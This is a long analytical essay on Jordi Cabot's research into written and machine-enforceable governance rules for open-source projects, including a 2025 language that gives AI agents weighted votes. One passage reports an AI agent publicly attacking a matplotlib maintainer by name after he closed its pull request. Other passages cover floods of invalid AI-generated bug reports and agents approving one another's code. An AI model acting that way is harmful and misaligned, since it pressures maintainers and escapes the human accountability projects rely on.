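# Jordi Cabot's work on the governance of open-source and AI projects

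## What open-source governance is, and how many projects publish their rules

Jordi Cabot is a software engineering researcher at the University of Luxembourg and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. With Javier Cánovas Izquierdo of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya in Barcelona, Cabot argues that open-source projects should write down how they make decisions and use software to enforce the rules. Cabot has since extended this work to projects where AI programs work alongside people, and to AI models that anyone can download.

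Open-source software is software that anyone may read, use, change and share as code under its licence. Volunteers maintain much of it, and most other software depends on some of it. Developers usually keep a project on a hosting site such as GitHub, in a repository, a folder that holds the code, the project's documents and the record of every change. The licence states what outsiders may do with the code, but not who decides what goes into the next version. Project governance covers those decisions through rules on who decides what in a project, how, and by when.

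### One pull request

A user who finds a bug can correct it in a copy of the code and submit the correction as a pull request, a proposed change for review. Anyone with an account can usually comment on it, but only a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes, can merge it into the official code.

Projects differ in who holds that authority and how they use it. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) quotes the rules of several. Zellij, a program for working in text terminals, has a "Benevolent Dictator for Life" who hears the group's objections but has the final say on large decisions and can veto the group's decisions. In Distribution, which stores and serves packaged software, a required number of reviewers must approve a change before it goes in. Foster (2026), a consultant on open-source strategy, writes in *Open Source Governance Practices* that many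 projects work mainly by consensus, and suggests that they also provide for a vote when consensus fails.

Few projects commit to a deadline, and a pull request can wait for years. The package data.table is widely used for handling large tables in the statistics language R. Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues (2026) found in *Governance Matters* that, before the project reformed its governance in late 2023, pull requests opened in some months took more than 700 days on average to close.

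The person who sent the correction may also want a say in later decisions. Foster describes the usual arrangement as a ladder on which contributors become reviewers and then maintainers, with stated duties and powers at each step. The rules data.table adopted in its reform follow this pattern. Contributors send changes, bug reports or translations, members can work in the central repository, reviewers approve changes, committers merge them, and one maintainer publishes releases.

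None of this has to be in writing. In many projects the regulars simply know it.

### The case for writing the rules down

*For a More Transparent Governance of Open Source* (Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2023) begins with the newcomer, who does not know how a project is governed. The three-page article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main US society for computing. They write that everybody uses open-source software but few people contribute to it, and a handful of committed individuals end up maintaining projects on which a great deal depends. Missing information about governance makes the shortage of contributors worse. Potential contributors may expect that finding out how things work will take too long, or may fear that hidden power relations will limit what they can achieve. Users lose something too, because they may choose between similar projects by how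 healthy and open each community looks.

The remedy they propose is a single file that is easy to find and easy to read. They call it governance.md and would put it in the project's main folder. It should cover at least four things:

- the contribution workflow, meaning the steps a proposed change goes through
- the decision process for accepting contributions and for choosing which features come first
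- the timeline for those decisions
- the steps by which a person rises within the project

They also want ready-made templates for common governance models and rules precise enough for a program to process. They want users and contributors to ask for the file where it is missing, and they suggest that the foundations that house open-source projects could require it before accepting a project.

They are much less prescriptive about the content of the rules. They think no single model suits every project, and they grant that one-person rule seems to work well for some. But they would confine it to a project's early days, because part of a community under a dictator may split off with a copy of the code. Their example of a good transition is the programming language Python, which moved to a steering council after its founder, Guido van Rossum, stepped down. Linux, however, remains under its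 founder and has not broken up. Their advice is a judgement about risk, and they offer no data on how often one-person projects split.

Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot report that some projects react badly to the word "democratic" because they take it to mean that everybody votes and every vote weighs the same. They answer that a project could give more votes to people whose contributions have been more valuable. They do not say how to measure that value, which a project would have to decide before adopting the idea. They also recommend giving people who do not write code a voice on matters that affect them, though ordinary users need not have an opinion on the software's architecture.

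That last recommendation draws on an earlier study, *On the analysis of non-coding roles in open source development* (2022). In it, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot examined the 100 most-starred GitHub projects that produce packages for NPM, the package manager of the JavaScript platform Node. (A star is a user's mark of approval.) They sorted every recorded action into one of six roles. In the coding roles, developers submit code, reviewers assess it and mergers accept it. In the non-coding roles, reporters open issues, such as bug reports or feature requests, commenters discuss issues that other people opened, and reactors respond with an emoji.

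Most users took part in only one way. Of 28,468 users, about 71% did only one kind of non-coding activity: 11,759 only reacted, 4,988 only reported and 3,565 only commented. Another 800 only developed. Only 5.93% of users appeared in a coding role when they took up a second kind of activity, and 3.76% when they took up a third. These figures do not fit the common view that programmers do the non-coding work on the side. Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot therefore argue that projects should define tasks and rights for non-coders, including a part in governance. They add that core developers tend to react strongly against this suggestion.

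The study gives stronger evidence that these people exist than that they should vote. The largest group is people whose only recorded contribution is an emoji. The data also contained no text, so the study would have counted a translator as a developer if they submitted a translation as a change to the repository. It therefore provides little evidence about translators, designers and writers, who perhaps have the best case for a say.

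### How many projects publish their rules

Four surveys between 2016 and 2025 examined whether the 25 GitHub projects with the most stars at the time had governance rules. *Projects that make their rules explicit would see more participation* (Cánovas Izquierdo, 2018) reports the first two. The *Communications* article reports the third, from May 2022. *Towards Automated Governance* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues, including Cabot, 2025) reports the fourth, which replicated the third.

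| Year | Rules described | Described in part | Not described | Meaning of "in part" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 7 | 17 | some clues |
| 2018 | 5 | 1 | 19 | limited information |
| 2022 | 2 (8%) | 8 (32%) | 15 (60%) | two or three of the four items |
| 2025 | 2 (8%) | 17 (68%) | 6 (24%) | at least one of the four items |

The jump in the last row may overstate the progress. Ait and colleagues speak of slight improvements, due mainly to projects that now describe how to contribute, and even that may be generous given their figures for the separate items. Six projects (24%) explained who accepts code and how, five (20%) how to become a contributor, and four (16%) how long a review takes. Two projects covered everything and so appear in all three figures. That leaves nine such statements among the 17 partial projects, so at least eight of the 17 must have described a contribution workflow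 and nothing else. Under the 2022 definition those eight would not have counted as partial, and the share of partial projects in 2025 would be at most 36%, against 32% three years earlier.

The drop in full descriptions from five in 2018 to two in 2022 is also hard to interpret, because the criteria changed. In 2018 a project had to give enough information for a reader to understand its governance, while in 2022 it had to cover all four items. The projects also changed from one survey to the next, as Cánovas Izquierdo pointed out for the first pair. In 2022 one of the 25 projects, Node, had a governance.md file, and in 2025 none did, which may mean only that Node had left the list. With 25 projects, each one accounts for four percentage points of the result. The surveys are good evidence that even the most popular projects seldom publish a full set of rules, but they don't reliably show a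 trend.

In 2022, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot ran two searches that covered more projects in less depth. They first searched the readme files, or introductory pages, of GitHub's more than 200 million repositories for the word "governance" and found it in 21,114, about 0.01%. They then examined 13,937 repositories created since 2017 for packages in four software ecosystems: NPM, R, the web framework Laravel and the publishing system WordPress. None had a governance.md file. Files with instructions for contributors were more common, from about 4% of WordPress plugins to 23% of Laravel packages. Both searches were automatic, and the researchers warn that they could miss rules kept elsewhere or pick up the word in another sense. Another weakness of the first search is that it included repositories with one owner and no outside contributors, which have little to govern.

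An independent count had a similar result for projects that people do use. Oliveira and colleagues searched the 1,000 most-starred repositories under each of eight licences for files with "governance" in their names. Of these 8,000 repositories, 72 (0.9%) had such a file, but the file had content in only 54. Forty of the 72 used the Apache-2.0 licence. This search, too, would have missed rules on a project's website.

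A governance file does not always make clear who does what. In the 54 files with content, Oliveira and colleagues found that the same title often carried different duties in different projects, and that different titles covered nearly the same job. "Maintainer" had the least consistent meaning. At marimo, a Python tool, maintainers are the "ultimate authority" on the project's direction and also sort incoming bug reports, a task that other projects give to a separate team. Some files left out voting rules or the criteria for promotion. Counting files also doesn't show whether anyone follows them.

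### Whether published rules bring contributors

The title of Cánovas Izquierdo's 2018 article predicts that projects will see more participation if they make their rules explicit. None of the four surveys could test this, because they recorded what projects had written and not who participated afterwards. Other researchers have come closer to testing it, with mixed results.

One difficulty is that growth may lead projects to publish rules. Gaughan, Champion and colleagues (2025), in *The Introduction of README and CONTRIBUTING Files in Open Source Software Development*, traced when a CONTRIBUTING file first appeared in 714 projects whose software is part of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The file tells newcomers how to submit a change, so it covers the workflow item on Cabot's list. The median project published it 1,806 days, almost five years, after its first recorded change.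 In a typical project, activity climbed by about 3.9 changes a week over the three weeks before publication, rose by another 2.6 in the week of publication, and then fell by about 3.5 a week.

Gaughan and colleagues found no evidence that publishing the file caused growth, but they do not conclude that it drove people away. Projects may publish one shortly before a release, when work is about to slacken anyway. The finding matters when comparing projects with and without rules, because busy projects will tend to have more paperwork whether or not it did them any good. The result bears only partly on governance.md. Most of the first versions ran to under 250 words, and the main topics were technical steps, with nothing on building a community and little to ease fears of hidden power.

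Governance files also grow over time. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared the earliest and latest versions of the governance files of 637 repositories. The researchers used language-processing software to identify who the rules covered, what actions they regulated, and whether the wording permitted or required those actions. The average number of types of role rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of types of action rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Part of the increase came from the later files being longer, but a smaller increase remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of statements. The balance between "may", "should" and "must" barely changed, and permissions outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to 1.

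Noori and colleagues interpret this as projects moving gradually from founder rule to community rule by adding to their rules. This assumes that a governance file marks such a move, which is not always true, since Zellij's file provides for a dictator for life. In more than half of the 637 repositories, the two versions also dated from the same day, so the main comparisons rely on the 279 that changed over a longer period. The study covers only the texts and does not measure contributions. Oliveira and colleagues also chose not to link the files they read to outcomes, but they warn that written rules that pile technical, managerial and community duties on maintainers can entrench the overload that such rules should relieve.

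*Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) studied 208 candidates for the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that houses open-source projects. Candidates go through a trial period called the Incubator and then either graduate into the foundation or retire from the programme, which gave the researchers an outcome to work with. They extracted recurring activities from the developers' emails and scored how closely the wording of each resembled the foundation's written rules. Topics with more rules did not have significantly more activity (correlation 0.23), but the activity on those topics resembled the rules more closely (0.74).

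Projects whose activity more closely matched the written voting procedure were more likely to graduate, and the link held after the researchers removed rules that apply only at the end of the trial. Attention to the most heavily regulated topics did not predict graduation, and neither did closeness to the rules on those topics. Projects with more activity around compulsory progress reports were more likely to fail, probably because the foundation asks struggling projects to report more often. Reporting became a burden for one small project, Apache Gossip, before it retired. These are correlations, and similar wording is only a rough sign that a project obeyed a rule. Every candidate also had the same published rules, so the study cannot compare projects with and without rules. The results do suggest that a voting procedure people actually use is more valuable than a long set of rules.

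The closest thing to a direct test is the reform of data.table. The project had depended on a single lead maintainer, and unanswered pull requests were piling up. Members began discussing new rules in public in August 2023 and adopted them that December. Oliveira and colleagues compared about a year of activity before the adoption with about a year after it. New contributors rose from around one a month to around three. Three or four people typically opened pull requests each month before the reform, and as many as 14 did in a month afterwards. The number of open pull requests had been growing by about 2.5 a month, but after the reform it fell by about one a month, a statistically significant change in trend.

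The most striking result is that the average time to close a pull request fell from over 700 days to under a week, but this probably exaggerates the improvement. The averages are grouped by the month in which requests were opened, and a request opened shortly before the data end cannot have a recorded wait of two years. The evidence on newcomers is also weaker than the monthly averages suggest. A test found no significant change in the trend of new contributors (p = 0.88), although it compares growth rates and would miss a one-time jump in their number.

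The 17 contributors who completed a survey were mostly favourable. None disagreed that decisions had become more transparent, but 70% were neutral on whether decisions had become fairer. The few negative answers on roles, conflicts and engagement came from people with more than three years in the project.

The data.table case does not show how much of the gain came from the written rules. During the same period, the project received money from the US National Science Foundation for outreach and ran translation, mentoring and community-building work, any of which could have brought people in. The reform also gave more people the power to review and merge, so some of the gain may come from having more people working on the queue rather than from publishing the rules. Two of the five researchers listed the data.table project as their affiliation. Oliveira and colleagues call the governance changes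 a catalyst but accept that they cannot rule out other explanations.

Ait and colleagues in Cabot's group have so far only planned a study comparing contributions before and after projects commit to an explicit governance model, and checking whether the projects follow it. Such a study would need a comparison group of similar projects that did not change their rules. It would also have to distinguish publishing existing rules from adopting new ones, because the 2023 article's case for publishing rules does not depend on what the rules are.

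## The 2015 language for writing and enforcing project rules

A project that publishes its rules in a governance.md file still relies on people to apply them. In *Enabling the definition and enforcement of governance rules in open source systems*, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2015) proposed that software do part of this work. They designed a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one purpose, in which a project states who decides on its tasks, how, and by when. A decision engine reads these rules, counts the votes, and carries out the result. They presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in May 2015. In their 2023 article, they recommended the language as a possible starting point for projects that want precise rules.

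### An earlier voting tool

Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot had already built a tool that counted votes, Collaboro, which they first presented in 2013. It lets the future users of a specialised language take part in designing it. *Collaboro* (2016) illustrates the process with an imaginary language for assigning flights to an airport's baggage belts. A user notices that the language cannot express how much a belt holds and proposes a change. The others vote for it, and a developer suggests how to implement it. The user votes against the suggestion and explains why, and the developer revises it until everybody agrees. The tool keeps the whole exchange, so people can later look up the reasons for the language's design.

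The design allowed several ways of counting votes, but the tool supported only unanimity. Two small groups used the tool for real work. Five members of the research team spent two weeks on a language for analysing existing software. Six researchers in three groups then spent three weeks on metamodels for moving projects from Google Code to GitHub. A metamodel defines a language's concepts and how they may be combined. The participants' one common complaint was that they could vote only yes or no.

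They also ran into the harder question of whether a group should wait, and for how long, when one person had not voted and everyone else agreed. In Collaboro, a community manager had to keep the process moving. The governance language handles this with deadlines and minimum numbers of votes, and the 2016 article mentions plans to give Collaboro similar ways of defining how a group decides.

### The parts of a rule

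In a post on the website Modeling Languages, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot used Collaboro itself as their first example of a project with rules in the new language. It had a couple of developers and needed only one rule:

```
R1 : LeaderDriven {
   applied to All
   when TaskReview, PatchReview, Release
   default None
   deadline D1
}
```

R1 is the rule's name, and "LeaderDriven" is the decision method, which means the project's leader decides. The next line applies the rule to all tasks. The "when" line lists the stages at which the rule applies. At task review, the leader decides whether to take up a proposed fix or feature, at patch review whether to accept the code written for it, and at release whether to include the result in the next version. "Default None" apparently means that no other procedure takes over if the leader fails to decide. Separate lines at the top of the file declare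 the role of leader and set the deadline D1 to seven days.

When a group decides, the rule also specifies which roles may vote and the minimum number of votes. It can limit voting to people who are currently available. The decision method may be a majority (more than half) or a ratio (a share of support that the project chooses).

Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot point out that Collaboro's users could suggest changes but had no vote. The language can therefore describe one-person rule as easily as a democracy. Each project chooses how it is governed, and the language makes those rules visible.

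### The Apache example

Their second example is a partial set of rules for the Apache web server. It has two rules, both for task review. One covers tasks tagged "code" and requires 100% agreement. The other covers all remaining tasks and requires a majority. Both require at least three people to vote and set a deadline of two days. Developers, committers (who can change the official code), and the members and chair of the project management committee may vote.

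Suppose three people vote for a task and one votes against, so support is 75%. A code task fails because it needs 100%, while any other task passes because it needs only more than half. If only two people vote, neither kind of task can pass, even if both vote in favour.

In the 3–1 case, the result depends entirely on the tag. The example does not specify who may add or remove tags, so someone with that power could change the outcome without voting.

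Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot acknowledge that Apache's documentation does not give the precise length of the deadline. They added the two days themselves. Their example differs in other ways from the Apache Software Foundation's voting page and the Apache HTTP Server Project's guidelines.

| | Example in the language | Apache's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whose votes count | All four roles, equally | Mainly invited members; other votes are advisory |
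| Minimum for approval by vote | Three votes | Three binding votes in favour |
| A vote against a code change | Brings support below 100% | A veto, valid only with a reason |
| Nobody votes | The task is not accepted | The proposal usually goes ahead |
| Time allowed | Two days | Generally at least 72 hours |

Some of these differences would change results. If the minimum of three refers to votes cast, two votes for and one against would approve a non-code task in the language. The same proposal would fail under the web server project's majority rule, which requires three votes in favour. Apache uses "developer" for anyone who contributes time, code, documentation or resources. Under the example, three such people could approve a code task on their own and one could block it. The project would normally treat their votes as advice, except that the main author of the part in question also has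 a binding vote. The project also lets members veto changes to documentation, whereas in the example a task without the "code" tag needs only a majority.

The largest difference concerns silence. Under the project's guidelines, a member can usually commit a routine fix first, and it stands unless somebody objects. Apache's name for this is lazy consensus. Only major changes need advance notice and approval. The example would instead turn down every task that failed to attract three votes in two days, which could stop a good deal of uncontroversial work in a project run by volunteers. (The group's 2025 language includes lazy consensus as a decision method.)

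The two-day limit is also shorter than the foundation's recommended minimum, which is meant to let people in every time zone vote. It may be based on older practice, although Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot do not say so. Under the Apache HTTP Server Project's *Apache voting rules and guidelines*, an obsolete document last modified in 1997, a patch could go through if 48 hours passed without a veto and its author had asked for this procedure. Formal votes had to stay open for at least three days, except in an emergency. The project has edited its guidelines since 2015, but the 1997 document already required three votes in favour and no vetoes.

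A project could fix much of the example by editing it, for instance to restrict voting to committers and lengthen the deadline. Vetoes are harder to formalise. The foundation counts a veto only if it comes with a technical justification, such as a security problem. A simple program can check that the voter has written something, but a person has to judge whether it is a technical reason.

Writing rules formally can also reveal questions that a project hasn't settled. The web server project's guidelines end with a list of open issues, including a better definition of lazy consensus and a possible two-week limit on vetoes. Anyone translating those guidelines for a decision engine would have to settle such points, and could supply an answer that the project never agreed on, as happened with the two days.

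### The form, the plain text and the engine

Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot provided an online form that generates the rules, so projects did not have to write the language by hand. They also provided a translator that turns the rules into English for the governance.md file. Each translated rule comes with a permanent link to the same rule in other forms, including the DSL. Collaboro's single rule becomes three English sentences, one for each stage. The translation is readable but a little mechanical, since the project's one leader decides "unanimously" in all three sentences.

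They built the decision engine on Mylyn, an add-on for the Eclipse programming environment. Mylyn connects to issue trackers, where projects record bugs and requests. The engine applies the rules and updates each task's status in the tracker, where people already follow the work.

In the paper's abstract, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot write that they "believe" the approach will make development more transparent and easier to trace, and will partly automate governance. As evidence, they mention a working implementation there, but no trial in a project. The two published examples show that the language can express a very simple arrangement and a simplified version of a complicated one. They don't show whether using the language would help a project decide faster or treat people more fairly.

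### Schneider's objection

Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder used to favour a similar approach for online communities in general. In *Modular Politics*, Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2020) observed that most community platforms lack familiar institutions such as juries and term limits, and proposed a software layer that would supply these as modules. Members of a group chat could, for instance, install a referendum module and use it to vote out the administrator.

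By February 2026 Schneider had come to doubt this strategy. *Constitutional agents for online governance* does not discuss Cabot's work, but its argument applies to any system that runs on fixed rules. Schneider accepts that such rules have a real advantage, since members can expect the software to follow them whoever benefits. But people find ways to keep to the letter of a clear rule while defeating its purpose, and fixed rules do not produce leadership or good judgement. Once they become even moderately complex, they may also strengthen the technical experts whose power they were supposed to limit, because few other people understand them.

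Schneider supports this with experience rather than measurements, citing the difficulty of building such a system and the manipulation that has troubled organisations governed through blockchain software. The Apache Software Foundation gives a related warning on its voting page: people who want to avoid a conflict often turn to a rule or a process, and neither is a good substitute for resolving it.

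Schneider's alternative is a "constitutional agent". A community writes a constitution in ordinary language, and an AI agent, a program built on a language model that acts with some autonomy, carries it out on the community's platform. The constitution can set exact rules, such as the share of votes needed to amend it, and describe the community's values to guide the agent in cases nobody foresaw. Members could keep the power to override the agent by a large majority. Part of the inspiration came from Anthropic, which guides its AI model Claude with a long, readable essay and not just a list of commands. Schneider has since published a prototype, *agentic-govbot*, which works on the social network Mastodon, cites the constitution in its records and lets a supermajority reverse its actions.

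Cabot's work partly addresses this, since the form and the English translation let people use the rules without learning the language. The templates that Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot called for in 2023 would fit with existing efforts such as GitHub's *Minimum Viable Governance* (2021), a written agreement that maintainers adapt, sign and store with their code. In *Bridging governance gaps in human agent collaboration*, a Modeling Languages post about the 2025 language, Cabot's group lists forms and chatbots among its next steps.

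These measures could address the complaint that only programmers can read the rules, at least while the rules are short. They do less about who controls the engine, because the person who installs it, connects it to the issue tracker and repairs it will usually be a technical expert.

The objection about judgement is weaker than it first appears, because in the 2015 language people still assess each proposal and the software only counts their votes. Schneider thinks that working systems of government need this mixture of fixed procedure and human discretion. The difficulty arises when the rules themselves need interpretation, such as when a tag is disputed or the reason for a veto may not be technical, though an AI agent could at least read that reason.

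But Schneider concedes that agents can respond differently to the same instructions and that their training can bias them. A contributor who loses a vote can recount it, but an agent's reading of a constitution is harder to check, even when the agent cites the passage it relied on. Fixed software is safer for counting votes. An agent may be more useful for flagging doubtful cases, if people can overrule it.

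### Adoption

In the 2025 survey by Ait and colleagues, none of the 25 most-starred projects used a DSL for governance. The survey could not detect use in smaller projects, but the only project that Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot presented in their post as having adopted a rule in the language was their own Collaboro. According to Modeling Languages' *Collaborative definition of DSLs*, Collaboro is no longer maintained, although the group plans to build a new version.

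Large projects continue to write their rules in prose. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) traced the governance documents of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, which provide software for building AI models. Over time, more of their rules had gone into separate files for particular tasks and roles. These files may suit the people who do those tasks, but they depart from the single source of rules that Cabot recommends. Schneider's work on plain-language rules also extends to software projects. CommunityRule's *Add a Rule to a software project's Git repository* explains how to export rules from Schneider's drafting tool as a text file and store them with the code.

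In their 2023 article, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot gave the lack of proper tools as one reason projects do not define their governance. Their form and language had been available for eight years by then, so either tools were not the main obstacle or these tools did not suit the projects.

One practical reason may be that the 2015 decision engine depended on Eclipse, which had been an obstacle for Collaboro. A lead developer working on an extension to AADL, a language for describing embedded systems, wanted to use Collaboro for the committee's discussions, but it soon became clear that asking members to install Eclipse just to discuss the language would be too much. The team built a web version but could not finish the tools for importing the committee's earlier discussions in time for its meetings, and the wider test never took place. The decision engine's 2025 successor connects directly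 to GitHub.

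## The 2025 language for projects shared by people and AI agents

The 2015 governance language was designed for human voters. Ait and colleagues presented its successor at the Automated Software Engineering conference in Seoul in November 2025. The new language, which they call a first step, also lets a project give votes to AI agents and set how much each vote counts. Within a few months, agents had become a practical problem for several projects.

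### Agents under rules written for people

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request at matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. No person had vouched for the change. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it two days later because matplotlib does not let agents take part directly. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy had adopted an AI policy weeks earlier, but its members found that the policy assumed a person would answer for every contribution.

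Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the policies of these two projects with those of four other organisations. They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure of AI use, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and reviewers' workload.

| Organisation | Score out of 30 | Agents acting without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM (compiler tools) | 20 | Prohibited |
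| matplotlib | 18 | Prohibited, with possible bans |
| OpenInfra (cloud software) | 18 | Not addressed, but AI use needs a label |
| SymPy | 12 | Not addressed |
| Apache Software Foundation | 10 | Not addressed |
| Linux Foundation | 7 | Not addressed |

The ranking deserves some caution because no independent coders have repeated the scoring, and Manita proposed an amendment on agents to SymPy, which SymPy closed without adopting. The totals also compare groups with different aims, since the two foundations at the bottom focus on licensing and leave oversight to their projects.

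None of the six policies limits how many contributions reviewers must handle. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports through HackerOne in February 2026. AI-generated reports had pushed submissions to about eight times the normal rate, and none of them proved valid, compared with more than 15% of reports in the past.

Agents now review code as well as write it. In September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot, its AI assistant, could give approvals that count toward the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots. If a repository requires only one approval, one agent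 could write a change and another could approve it.

The companies that sell coding agents also limit how the agents are used, but mostly by contract. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the companies' terms of service leave enforcement to users and provide no technical means for it. The paper recommends turning these limits into rules that software can process, as Cabot's group had proposed for a project's own rules.

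### The parts of a policy

A policy in the 2025 language has four parts. One of them, the scope, sets where the policy applies, which can be a whole project, an activity such as testing, or a single task such as a patch. A project can therefore have one rule for its documentation and a stricter one for its code.

Participants can be people or agents, and both can hold a role such as maintainer. Each can have a vote value, which sets how much their vote counts. A person can also have a profile with attributes such as gender. An agent can have values for autonomy (how far it acts without a person), explainability (how well people can understand its decisions) and confidence. Ait and colleagues suggest that a project might give a highly autonomous agent more freedom, or treat an agent's decisions as advice only if they are hard to understand.

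The policy itself sets the decision method. As in the 2015 language, this can be a majority vote, a vote with another threshold or a decision by a leader. A project can also choose consensus, including Apache's lazy consensus, where silence counts as agreement. Composed policies combine several methods, either in sequence or in parallel. The project chooses whether all of them must pass or just one, and votes can carry over from one stage to the next.

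The result can be a yes or no, as with a pull request, or a choice between candidates, as in an election. A composed policy could require a project's security maintainers to approve a change before all the maintainers vote on it.

As before, the conditions can set a deadline and a minimum turnout. They can also exclude named people from the vote. Some conditions apply before the decision and others after it.

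### From pull request to merge

Suppose somebody opens a pull request to fix a bug. GitHub notifies the decision engine, which creates a record of the case, looks for the policies that cover it and sets the deadline. When a reviewer approves or rejects the change, the engine checks that the reviewer is allowed to vote, then stores the vote in a ballot box with the reviewer's identity, the time and the reason given. At the deadline, the engine counts the votes and carries out the result, for instance by merging the change. It can follow many cases at once.

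The engine counts votes only after the deadline, so even a change with unanimous support on the first day would apparently have to wait. Lazy consensus carries a more serious risk in a project that receives many pull requests from agents, because a change that nobody had time to read would pass. A project could prevent this by using lazy consensus only for changes from people the maintainers know, or by requiring a minimum number of votes.

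### Counting Joe's and Mike's votes

Ait and colleagues illustrate the language with a small project that has three maintainers and a ten-day deadline for voting on a task. Joe is a person with a vote value of 0.7. Mike is an agent with a confidence of 0.8 and no stated vote value. The policy excludes the third maintainer, Paul, from this vote. A proposal needs 40% positive votes to pass.

If Joe votes yes and Mike votes no, the result depends on how the engine uses these numbers. At least four methods are possible:

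| Counting method | Share in favour | Passes at 40%? | Passes at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's confidence is his weight | 0.7 / 1.5 = 47% | Yes | No |
| Mike's weight is 1, whatever his confidence | 0.7 / 1.7 = 41% | Yes | No |
| Every voter counts once | 1 / 2 = 50% | Yes | Only if exactly half is enough |
| Joe's 0.7, divided by the number of voters | 0.7 / 2 = 35% | No | No |

Neither the paper nor the introductory page of BESSER-PEARL's *Governance Decision Engine*, the code repository that Cabot's group maintains, specifies the method. The best clue is the group's post on Modeling Languages, which describes a policy for changes to a project's Chinese documentation. In that example, contributors who speak Chinese have a higher weight, and an agent's weight is "based on the confidence" it has in its results. This suggests the first method, although the post gives no formula.

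Under the first method, Mike, the agent, has more power than Joe. If the threshold were 50%, Mike's support alone would come to 53% and pass, while Joe's would come to 47% and fail, so Mike would win every disagreement between them. At the example's 40% threshold, a proposal passes if either of them supports it, which is odd for a rule that the listing calls a majority policy. Anyone adopting the language would first need to know the counting method, because the same file could produce different decisions under different methods.

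### Who sets an agent's confidence

In the example, 0.8 is a fixed number set by hand in the policy file, whereas the Modeling Languages post describes confidence in particular results, which would change from one pull request to the next. The problem with a fixed number is that whoever edits the file decides how much power the agent has, while an agent that reports its own confidence gets a larger vote if it is overconfident. Ait and colleagues do not explain how a project would measure confidence, autonomy or explainability.

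Other researchers doubt that one number is enough. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can be unsure because of an ambiguous request, missing information or conflicting evidence, among other reasons, and that each calls for a different response. An agent that does not understand a pull request should ask the author about it, and lowering the agent's vote to 0.4 would not help. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) adds that how much people should trust an agent changes with its autonomy and with how long its output stays in use, which a fixed value cannot reflect.

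Confidence scores have still been useful in some systems. Kaesberg's *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024) describes an earlier system, ReConcile, in which each agent gives an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determine which answer is chosen. ReConcile clearly outperformed the approach its designers compared it with. But its agents also ran on different language models, so part of the gain may have come from their wider range of knowledge.

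A project could make an agent's confidence value more meaningful by checking it against the agent's record. Of the votes an agent casts with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be right, judged for instance by whether the project later had to reverse the change. The engine already stores each vote with its time and reason, which would provide part of the data.

### Many agents with one operator

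One person can easily run a hundred agents. The attributes that Ait and colleagues describe for an agent do not include who operates it, and without that information a project cannot tell whether ten agents represent ten people or one. The project also has nobody to hold responsible, a gap that SymPy's members found in their own policy. Manita and Amari regard verifying agents' identity as a problem for hosting sites like GitHub, since no single project can solve it.

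Agents with different operators may still make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that agents often share training data and respond to prompts in similar ways, so many of them can reach the same wrong answer. Suppose each of five agents is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, their unanimous vote will be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent's.

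Open-source projects already have a similar problem with companies whose employees hold many of the votes. In *Implementing Org-Balanced Voting*, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, recommends limiting each employer to two votes. Projects that allowed six still found that power concentrated in one company. CNCF recommends the limit mainly for elections and strategy, and would leave code review to individual maintainers. However, agents are most likely to vote in code review.

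The 2025 paper describes no such limit for agents, but a project could partly make up for this by composing policies. It could hold separate votes for people and agents and require both to pass. Someone with a hundred agents could then block a change but not force one through. If blocking were also a problem, the project could treat the agents' vote as advice.

### Weighting votes by gender or ethnicity

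The profiles are the most contentious part of the design. Joe's profile lists him as male and Hispanic. Ait and colleagues include such attributes to support fair representation, and they say the language can express "positive and negative discrimination". They cite research that found diverse teams were more productive and produced more innovative solutions. They also plan a tool to check whether a project's list of participants is biased against certain communities.

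That research supports bringing a wider range of people into a project. It provides much less support for giving them unequal votes, which could make members feel that the project values them for their category. The example shows how easily this could happen, because Joe, the only participant with a stated ethnicity, is also the only one with a stated vote value. That value is 0.7, so his vote counts for less if the normal value is 1. This is presumably an accident of the illustration, as nothing in the file links the value to his profile.

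Ait and colleagues do not discuss whether such weighting is lawful, which would depend on the country and probably on whether the voters are employees or volunteers. European Union law also restricts storing or otherwise processing data on ethnic origin unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent. A project that followed Cabot's advice on openness and published its policy file would also publish its members' ethnicity.

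The Chinese documentation example is easier to defend because knowing the language is directly relevant to the decision. A project could also pursue fair representation while keeping votes equal, for instance by requiring a mixed group of reviewers.

### Tests so far

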